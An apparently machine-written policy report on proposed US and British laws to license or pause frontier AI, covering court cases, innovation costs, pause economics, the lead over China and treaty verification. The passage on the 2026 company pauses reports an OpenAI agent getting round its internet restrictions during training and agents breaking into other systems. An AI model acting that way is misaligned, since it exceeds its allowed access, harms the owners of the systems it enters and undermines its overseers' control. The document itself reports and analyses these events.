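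The government's case is stronger than the insults suggest. An army has to know that its software will work, and a customer may refuse a supplier's terms. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, answered that this reading lets the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions officials dislike, even lawful ones applied in good faith. Her objection seems a sound warning to anyone drafting an AI law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough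 that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of nearly every software company.

Timing mattered as much as the wording. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the label while the case continued, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). Its final ruling came 206 days after Hegseth's formal decision. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

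Anthropic could wait because it had lost only one kind of customer. The Washington court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. A suspended licence would have stopped Anthropic's whole frontier business. At Larkfield's $4.8 million a day for idle chips, 206 days would cost almost $1 billion, and most companies would give in long before then.

### Which safeguards would help?

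Publishing reasons takes little effort and is quite useful. Lin could compare the Pentagon's stated fear with its behaviour because the record contained both. Officials will want to keep some evidence about dangerous models secret, so a statute should let judges and lawyers with security clearance read that evidence.

Requiring a hearing before the decision helps only if skipping it has consequences. In its petition, Anthropic complains that the court's majority excused missing procedural steps because they "would not have affected" the decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. An AI law could make an order lapse if officials skip the required notice, except in real emergencies.

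For emergencies, a short deadline matters more than a right of appeal. American judges can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days. An AI regulator could similarly stop Larkfield's run at once, then have 14 days to persuade a judge that the danger is real. The run would stay stopped in the meantime, so the deadline would reduce safety very little. The regulator would have to start the case, which is important for a small firm that can't afford to sue the government.

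Judicial warrants protect companies from inspections meant to harass them. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), American safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, though they don't have to suspect a crime. The Supreme Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, and the government would surely argue that licensed AI is one of them. Congress could settle the matter by requiring warrants except when delay might let someone copy or delete a model. Parliament could add the same rule to the British draft's provisions for inspecting business premises.

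Legislative review works better for general rules than for decisions about single companies. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to cancel an official's decision only by passing a measure that goes to the president to sign or veto. The joint resolution that S. 2938 requires for a new definition of a covered system meets this condition. It is a strong check on a secretary who wants more power, but far too slow to help a company whose training run has been stopped. In Britain, a long suspension would be harder to hide among other business if Parliament had to vote, rather than just hear a statement, each time the home secretary renewed an emergency direction.

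Separating the people who write the rules from those who prosecute would protect British developers more than American ones. In Britain the Crown Prosecution Service normally decides whom to charge without direction from ministers, so a home secretary who had quarrelled with Larkfield could not simply order a trial. In the United States an AI secretary and the attorney general would both answer to the president, who could put pressure on both to punish Larkfield. The separation between the American government and the courts is more reliable. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) held that the securities regulator must prove fraud to a jury, rather than to in-house judges, before it can collect a civil fine. The right to a jury may or may not extend to breaches of an AI licence, but Congress could grant it in the statute.

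## What would oversight cost in innovation, and how could the law be evaluated?

Hearings and court deadlines can protect companies from a regulator that abuses its power, but even an honest and competent regulator delays some useful products and discourages others. Critics of the bills expect these losses to be much larger than any gain in safety.

### The critics' case

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on the day its sponsors announced it. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro calls a ban "a profound mistake". He argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He says these benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks "remain speculative",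 so safety research should continue alongside development. Castro doesn't quantify the benefits or the risks, so his statement doesn't establish how small the risks would have to be for his conclusion to hold.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argues more generally for what he calls "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. His main reason is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay against public ownership, he calls markets a "discovery process" that officials cut short when they choose between technologies. An opinion piece in the Washington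 Examiner makes the same point about the internet, arguing that no regulator 30 years ago foresaw its online shops and small businesses.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. The bill sets no pass mark, so "veto" is an overstatement, although slow tests might still delay a release. Supporters see the bill's testing programme as a way for the government to learn what companies are building. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises it for providing "situational awareness".

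Much of this disagreement is about whether people can recover from a mistake. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, wants Congress to encourage experiments and tolerate errors that are "small and diverse" (Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*). That is good advice for most software, but supporters of a ban fear a single large error that could not be corrected. Such a threat might not meet Thierer's test of being concrete and near-term until it was too late to act.

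### Four kinds of cost

The critics' objections cover four kinds of loss. The most obvious is delayed benefits. Suppose Larkfield's new model would help chemists find a treatment that saves 20,000 lives a year. If a licensing board holds the model back for six months, 10,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can identify those people, so the board is unlikely to get the blame.

Compliance spending is easier to measure. Larkfield might employ 50 people at $500,000 each to prepare its application and pay $15 million for outside tests. The total of $40 million is a tenth of what it spends on chips for the run. Waiting can easily cost more, since three weeks with 100,000 idle chips would cost about $100 million.

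Third, the law would leave fewer competitors, because a start-up is much less able than Harwood to afford an application. With fewer developers, customers would probably pay more and get slower improvements, even if the regulator treated every applicant fairly.

Research that never starts is the hardest loss to count. Frazier warns that legal burdens may lead laboratories to give up experiments in new fields. A researcher who reads that the British draft makes automated AI research an offence may drop an idea, perhaps one for making AI safer, without telling anyone, so there would be no refused application to count.

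The four costs overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice. For example, if a start-up gives up because of the $40 million bill, there is less competition and the research for its planned product never starts.

### Evidence from drugs, reactors and apps

Economists have studied drug approval the longest. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) used the pre-1962 relation between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict that, without the law, companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year. They introduced about 16. After allowing for the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

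Other things changed in those years too. Chemists may already have made the easy discoveries, and thalidomide had made companies more careful. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So much of the American fall would probably have happened anyway, but regulation may have roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

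Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees, used the money to hire more reviewers, and worked to deadlines. A later study by Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster decisions saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It put the loss from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years. For AI, this suggests that understaffing a regulator to save public money could do far more harm than the savings justify.

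Licensing a nuclear reactor can be slow and expensive. NuScale, an American company, applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and says it spent more than $500 million on the application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not finish certifying the design until January 2023. But licensing explains only part of what reactors cost. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that expenses such as supervising workers caused more than half of the increase in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet its construction costs fell over several decades, according to Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016).

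The best-known evidence on software comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the launch rate of new ones. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that users' long-run benefit from the store fell by about a third. Most apps fail, but nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed, so fewer new apps also means fewer future successes. The study doesn't estimate the value of the privacy people gained, and it has no clean comparison group because the law affected nearly the whole store.

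These figures don't transfer directly to AI. The data protection law applied even to a student with one app, while a threshold of 10^26 operations excludes nearly every small firm, so the app study probably exaggerates how many AI developers would leave. Delay matters more for AI than for drugs. A six-month wait takes up 5% of the sales life of a drug that sells for ten years, but a third of the life of a model replaced after eighteen months. Drug researchers could also count the patients whom regulation helped and harmed, whereas nobody has comparable data on the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe.

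### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently paused some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that, after the Hugging Face attack, it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

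The visible costs were small. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A week later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, at $2 an hour each, would have cost OpenAI only about $67 million, and less if it had used many of them to serve customers.

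This is weak evidence about a compulsory pause. Both companies had probably finished most of the training for their September models before they stopped, so any delay would affect later models. They chose what to stop and when, and could keep selling their existing products. A pause until a new government department was ready might last for years. Investors might then stop paying for data centres and researchers might leave, so a two-year pause could set innovation back far more than fifty times as much as a two-week one. The pauses are also weak evidence about the benefits of stopping, because nobody knows whether they prevented an accident.

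### How much would a narrow law affect?

Supporters of oversight argue that a high threshold exempts most useful AI. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts at a level more than 3,000 times higher. The models that banks use to detect fraud and hospitals use to read scans are mostly small too.

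This reply is strong on compliance costs and lost competitors, because few companies would have to apply, but weaker on delayed benefits. Castro's claim is about more capable systems, and a general model that can read a whole field's literature and plan experiments may speed up research in ways that AlphaFold can't. If the largest models produce most of the future benefits, a law that covers only those models could still delay much of the benefit.

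Supporters also point out that accidents set industries back. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan gradually shut down its reactors, and none ran between September 2013 and August 2015. OpenAI's pauses, which it made because its agents had broken into other systems, are a milder example. A licence that prevented such accidents might save the industry time. But Fukushima also supports the critics. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2019) estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdown led people to heat their homes less, which caused at least 1,280 deaths by 2014.

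### A break-even rule

A simple rule puts these considerations together. Let p₀ be the chance of a catastrophe without the law and p₁ the chance with it. If L is the loss from a catastrophe and B is the benefits forgone, the law is worth having when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > B

A convenient unit for B and L is a year of world output, now roughly $120 trillion. Suppose the law delays advanced AI by a year, the delay costs 1% of a year's output, and a catastrophe would cost ten years of output. For the law to break even, it must reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 ÷ 10, or 0.1 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.9%. If the delay costs 10% of a year's output, the chance must fall by 1 percentage point, for example from 2% to 1%.

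The cost of delay could be higher still if AI greatly increases growth. If growth would otherwise rise from 2% to 10% a year, a year's delay leaves output about 7% lower in every later year, because the economy stays one year behind. Over ten years, the loss adds up to about 70% of a year's output, so the chance of catastrophe would have to fall by seven percentage points to justify the delay. Some experts estimate that the whole risk is smaller than that. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

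But ten years of output is a low estimate of the loss from human extinction. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. GDP per person is about $85,000, so by this standard the death of everyone in the country would be a loss of about 118 years of output.

| Benefits forgone, as a share of one year's output | Required fall in risk if a catastrophe costs 10 years of output | Required fall in risk if it costs 118 years |
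|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.008 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 0.08 points |
| 70% | 7 points | 0.6 points |

Suppose a licensing law would cut a 5% risk by a tenth, or 0.5 percentage points. It would pass in the first row whatever a catastrophe costs, in the second row only if a catastrophe costs 118 years of output, and in the third row in neither case. Two people could therefore agree about what the law does but disagree about whether to enact it.

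People will probably disagree about what the law does, because nobody has measured how far any of these laws would reduce the risk. The law could even increase the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes research in which faster technological progress reduces existential risk because it brings safety technology sooner. But according to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that gradual adoption of a powerful technology may be best for society when its harms are uncertain and its makers don't bear all of them.

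### Why economists' answers vary so much

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied when the growth from AI would justify a risk of extinction. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has some chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is six times that, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop immediately. Jones says that he made up both risk figures, and a real estimate could easily be wrong by more than the difference between them.

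As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, Jones finds that society should continue for 40 years at a 1% annual risk of extinction. People would become 55 times richer, but face a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

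In the second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the technology. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (slowly) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
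| γ = 3 (quickly) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, wealth can add only a limited amount to wellbeing, so even unlimited consumption justifies little extra risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they directly offset the chance of dying. Castro's argument about medicine is therefore stronger than his argument about productivity, provided AI can deliver the cures. Jones's figures assume that AI raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

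Jones compares using AI with never using it, not with pausing it. He notes that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's paper, also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds the option of pausing to work on safety. It also allows for growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

If AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, each year that a pause delayed it would lead to roughly 40 million additional deaths worldwide, or 0.5% of the population. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.5 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost to the delay. The required reduction is smaller if we count years of life, because extinction would also kill young people, who have more years left, and much smaller if we count future generations.

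Jones's later paper deals with spending on safety rather than stopping. He starts with a 1% risk of extinction over a decade and assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of it, with a full year's GDP achieving half of that reduction. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. In ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly when the risk was low and the spending achieved little. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, using ordinary cost-benefit analysis that gives no special weight to the distant future (Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*).

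These results support taking the risk seriously, but they don't show that a particular law is a good way to reduce it. A ban that cost 5% of GDP and hardly affected the danger would fail Jones's test, just as a useless research programme would.

### Measuring whether the law works

An evaluator can't judge a law simply by counting catastrophes. If the law halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of going 20 years without one would rise from 82% to 90%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be likely with or without the law.

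Decisions on individual models are easier to check, though wrongful approvals are much more visible than wrongful refusals. A released model can turn out to do something the board believed it couldn't, but nobody gets to use a refused model. A second panel could decide a random sample of applications again without knowing the first result, and the regulator could retest refused models a year later with better methods. With only about 50 applications a year, these checks would produce a few useful case studies rather than a reliable error rate.

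The regulator should also publish its decision times, both the average and the slowest tenth. It should count from the developer's first application, because an agency can otherwise improve its figures by treating applications as incomplete. An evaluator should compare the time each decision took with what happened after release, because faster decisions are not always better. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times.

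Incident counts can mislead because a good reporting law increases the number of reports. A better measure would be the number of times agents enter other people's systems without permission, divided by the hours agents work. It would also help to record who discovered each incident. If victims keep finding break-ins before the developers do, the developers' monitoring isn't working.

To measure market entry, officials could count first-time applicants each year and record what their applications cost. They should also look for models just below the threshold. If several companies suddenly train models with 9 × 10^25 operations under a limit of 10^26, the law is probably changing the size of models without making them much safer. All these measures need a baseline, so the government should start collecting data before the law takes effect.

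### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The testing programme in S. 2938 would end after seven years unless Congress extended it (BillTrack50, 2025). This would force Congress to look at the evidence, and critics would not need to win a repeal vote to end a failed programme.

A useful law can also expire by accident. A federal programme to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists covered about 3,200 sites in 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it that July, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed. An AI licensing law could lapse in the same way just as models became more dangerous. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the law so that it continues for one year at a time whenever Congress misses the renewal deadline, while still requiring a vote.

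ControlAI's draft of the British bill has no expiry date. Instead, it requires the home secretary to present a "precautionary assessment" to Parliament before making rules on precursor skills. The assessment must describe the threats, explain how each precaution would reduce them, and give evidence that the precautions are adequate and restrict no more than the threats require. The home secretary must review it at least every six months and whenever the rules change significantly.

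A review every six months is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but it would cover only the precautions, not the ban on superintelligence or the offence of automated AI research. The home secretary would also be reviewing her own rules, and the draft doesn't expressly require her to tell Parliament about a review that changes nothing.

The assessment also leaves out most of the costs. A precaution that cost £10 billion could pass if nothing milder would deal with the threat, however unlikely the threat was. Another clause partly corrects this by requiring the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk that its work will improve a precursor skill, but it still doesn't count what the public loses. Parliament could keep the six-monthly review and add an independent one every three years, followed by a vote on whether to keep the law. The new review would cover benefits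 forgone, mistaken decisions and the effect on new companies. Parliament would also have to exempt the reviewers from the limits on using confidential records in ControlAI's draft.

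## What happens if other countries carry on?

A national law makes a catastrophe less likely only if it changes what developers build worldwide. Suppose American developers account for 80% of the danger, and a ban leads them to move a quarter of their work abroad. Even a perfectly enforced ban would then remove at most 60% of the danger, and the country that passed it would bear most of the burden.

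### The case against stopping alone

The Los Angeles Times reported that one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions has been that China could continue while America slows down. Opponents of a ban argue that if a country stops alone, its companies will move their money, engineers and chips to a more permissive country, and either they or a foreign rival will build the forbidden system anyway. If that system can break into well-defended networks, the country that stopped would have to protect its power grid and armed forces with older models.

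A country may also know less about the danger if its developers move abroad. If Harwood moved to a country without disclosure rules like California's, American officials would learn less about a system that could still reach American computers over the internet.

Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI development, accepts much of this argument. He writes that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. The main disagreement is over what a country should do before others agree to stop.

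People's answers depend heavily on whether they think superintelligence could be controlled. If its owner could control it, a country that came second might be permanently dominated by a rival. If nobody could, the country that built it would be among the victims, so there would be no point in winning the race.

### How easily could developers move?

Larkfield would need a new site with about 140 megawatts of power and permission to take its chips there. The chips would be hard to replace because so few companies make them. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. So if the United States stopped its own developers, it could work with a few allies to keep chips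 from anyone who tried to take their place.

Belfield warned in 2024 that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge clusters unnecessary. Some of the infrastructure is already moving abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a ban should state whether it covers American companies at such sites.

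### A 12-month pause and a four-month lead

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about four months. Chinese companies make most of the best open models, so this gap is a rough measure of the American lead over China. The true lead may be longer, because American companies use new models internally before releasing them, and because a model can match a rival on public tests but do worse in practical work.

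If all American developers stopped for 12 months while Chinese developers kept improving at their present speed, the Chinese companies would catch up after four months and be eight months ahead by the end.

But rivals might progress more slowly in the lead than they do when following. A follower can see which methods work and skip many failed experiments. It can also train its models on the answers the leader's models give. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, though Anthropic has an interest in this accusation because it campaigns for tighter chip controls. During an American pause, rivals could go on copying what the Americans had already built, so their progress might continue much as before for the first four months, after which they would have nobody to copy.

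Let L be the lead in months, P the length of the pause, and s the rivals' speed once they are in front, as a share of their earlier speed. If the pause is longer than the lead, the rivals finish ahead by

s × (P − L) months of progress

| Rivals' speed once in front | After a 12-month pause | After a 36-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months ahead | 32 months ahead |
| Half | 4 months ahead | 16 months ahead |
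| A quarter | 2 months ahead | 8 months ahead |

Nobody has measured s. It is surely above zero, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have published useful methods of their own, but a shortage of chips probably lowers it. The rivals still end up ahead in every row, so their dependence on copying reduces the American loss but does not prevent it.

Some of the loss would be temporary, because American companies could become the followers. If the new leaders still published their weights, Harwood could download the best model on the day the pause ended. But a government that thought the model gave it a military advantage would probably forbid publication, and American companies would then recover much more slowly.

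### Stopping first and negotiating afterwards

Supporters of a ban also argue that a country that restrains itself can credibly ask others to do the same. The history of nuclear testing supports both sides. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere unless other states did. The three countries signed a treaty banning such tests that August.

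Kennedy's promise was conditional, and his government could detect a large Soviet test from far away. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end when a new American department was ready, whatever China did. Congress could let the president lift the pause early if a rival trained a larger model. But the evidence would often be secret and uncertain, so a president who disliked the pause could easily use the exception to end it.

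### What the American bill does about other countries

Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. In the press release published in the Orlando Advocate, Casar says that "no one, anywhere" should build AI too powerful for humans to control. But a statement of policy cannot make a president negotiate seriously, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. According to Tom's Guide, the international provisions could be one of the bill's biggest challenges, because the Trump administration has emphasised AI development and American competitiveness.

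The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Presidents can loosen these controls, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Members of both parties want Congress to have more say. A Senate bill, *To require the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security*, also called the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require a licence to export certain chips or transfer them within a foreign country. Its backers include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen.

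In March 2026, Sanders proposed a different export rule in a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). The bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect workers and guard humanity against AI's existential risks. This would make it harder for developers to escape the moratorium by building data centers abroad. Read literally, the restriction would also apply to many American allies.

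Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" uses the same kind of condition but leaves the judgement to an international agency. A country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its AI rules, so governments would have a practical reason to join. The agreement would start with a register of individual chips and random audits of who holds them. An unconditional ban on chip sales to China would slow its developers sooner, but China would then gain nothing by accepting inspections. It would also have more reason to build its own chip industry, which foreign officials could not track.

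### The British duty to seek a treaty

Section 32 of ControlAI's May draft requires the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with inspections and with measures to induce other states to join. She must hold at least one meeting of ministers in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament on the negotiations. The only governments she must consult are those in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She can choose whether to talk to China, although a worldwide ban could hardly work without China. Because her duty is only to "seek" an agreement, she would not break the law if every other government refused.

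The draft also requires the home secretary to have plans, within six months of the act's passage, for the possibility that someone abroad is about to build a superintelligence. The plans must coordinate the armed forces, intelligence services and police, and officials must rehearse them every six months. The draft does not specify what the armed forces would do.

Section 38 exempts work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. Since the law applies whenever a substantial part of the work happens in Britain, moving only Larkfield's chips to Norway would probably not be enough to avoid it. If Larkfield moved its researchers too and kept only a London office to approve the budget, prosecutors would have to argue that approving the budget was a substantial part of the work. If Larkfield did everything in Norway, its British owners would be safe from prosecution under this law.

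British criminal law usually doesn't apply abroad, but a 2001 act makes it a crime for a British person to develop a nuclear weapon anywhere in the world. Parliament could apply the same rule to superintelligence. This would remove a reason for British developers to move abroad, though it would not stop foreign developers.

### A proposed international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a treaty might contain. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the American bill. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, would have exceeded that limit. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10^23 operations, and inspectors would monitor permitted runs above 10^22.

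To enforce these limits, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so nobody could realistically break the main limit on one small, unmonitored cluster. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, and devices attached to the chips would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. People could keep using existing models.

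The agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier. Without that restriction, the compute limit would soon fail. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after three years the 16 chips could complete in about 67 days a training run that would take them five years today.

The research limits are probably the hardest part to enforce. Barnett, who helped write the proposal, suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them secretly. But researchers could move to a country that refused to take part, and AI systems that do research themselves would make interviews much less useful. The limits would also affect much harmless work, because a method that makes training cheaper helps a hospital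 as much as a frontier laboratory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### *The Closing Window*

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks whether governments could still impose such an agreement if they waited. He lists 15 developments that could prevent it and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new approaches that need less training compute, and the creation, release and autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

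His central point is that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which a government can find, while running the finished model takes only a few. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. If a government waits until a dangerous model exists, it has to watch every small cluster that could run the model, as well as the few large ones that could train it.

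This is more urgent because open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds, a government that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model has about that long before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

Other developments would make chips harder to monitor. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading them to more places, and although most are still in large American data centres, the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish ways of training one model across several distant sites, which could let a developer combine many clusters that are each too small to monitor. Political changes could also end the chance of an agreement. Businesses may come to depend on AI, its developers may gain more influence over legislators, and a war between the United States and China would end any negotiation.

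The evidence for the individual trends is fairly good, but the ratings of what governments could reverse are Barnett's own judgements. He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or which model will be the dangerous one, so he concludes that governments should act early. Critics can object that an argument with no measurable limit could justify almost any restriction at any time.

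His immediate recommendations are much milder than a ban and would not stop AI development. He wants governments to find out where existing chips are, require new chips to work only if they report their location, and keep advanced chipmaking in few countries. He also wants small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying chips, which would give those companies even more power over their customers.

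### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The American name uses Trump's new term for all AI, so it does not imply that the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence in the bills' sense.

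An incident channel could be quite useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could use it to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But the channel would not limit either country's training runs. Barnett's proposals for early diplomacy go further, suggesting that the two governments tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do.

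### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that America could do something similar now. Under the treaty, signed in 1987, both countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, allowed inspectors to watch the gates of a missile factory in each country, and destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Barnett points to the later START treaties, under which the two countries accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

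Verification worked because missiles are large, come from a few factories and stay destroyed once cut up. AI chips and data centres share some of these features. An inspector can count chips, and a satellite can photograph a large data centre. Model weights are different, because an inspector who watches a company delete a file cannot tell whether other copies exist.

AI chips also have civilian uses, unlike nuclear missiles. The same chips can train a banned model one day and answer patients' questions the next, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. The computing power needed for a given level of AI falls every year, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb.

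Cheating on an AI treaty could also bring a much larger reward than cheating on a nuclear one. When each side had thousands of warheads, hiding ten more would hardly have changed the balance. If a single hidden superintelligence could disarm a rival, inspectors would have to detect almost every violation, which they have not managed under any arms treaty. The 1987 treaty had good inspections, but the United States still left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

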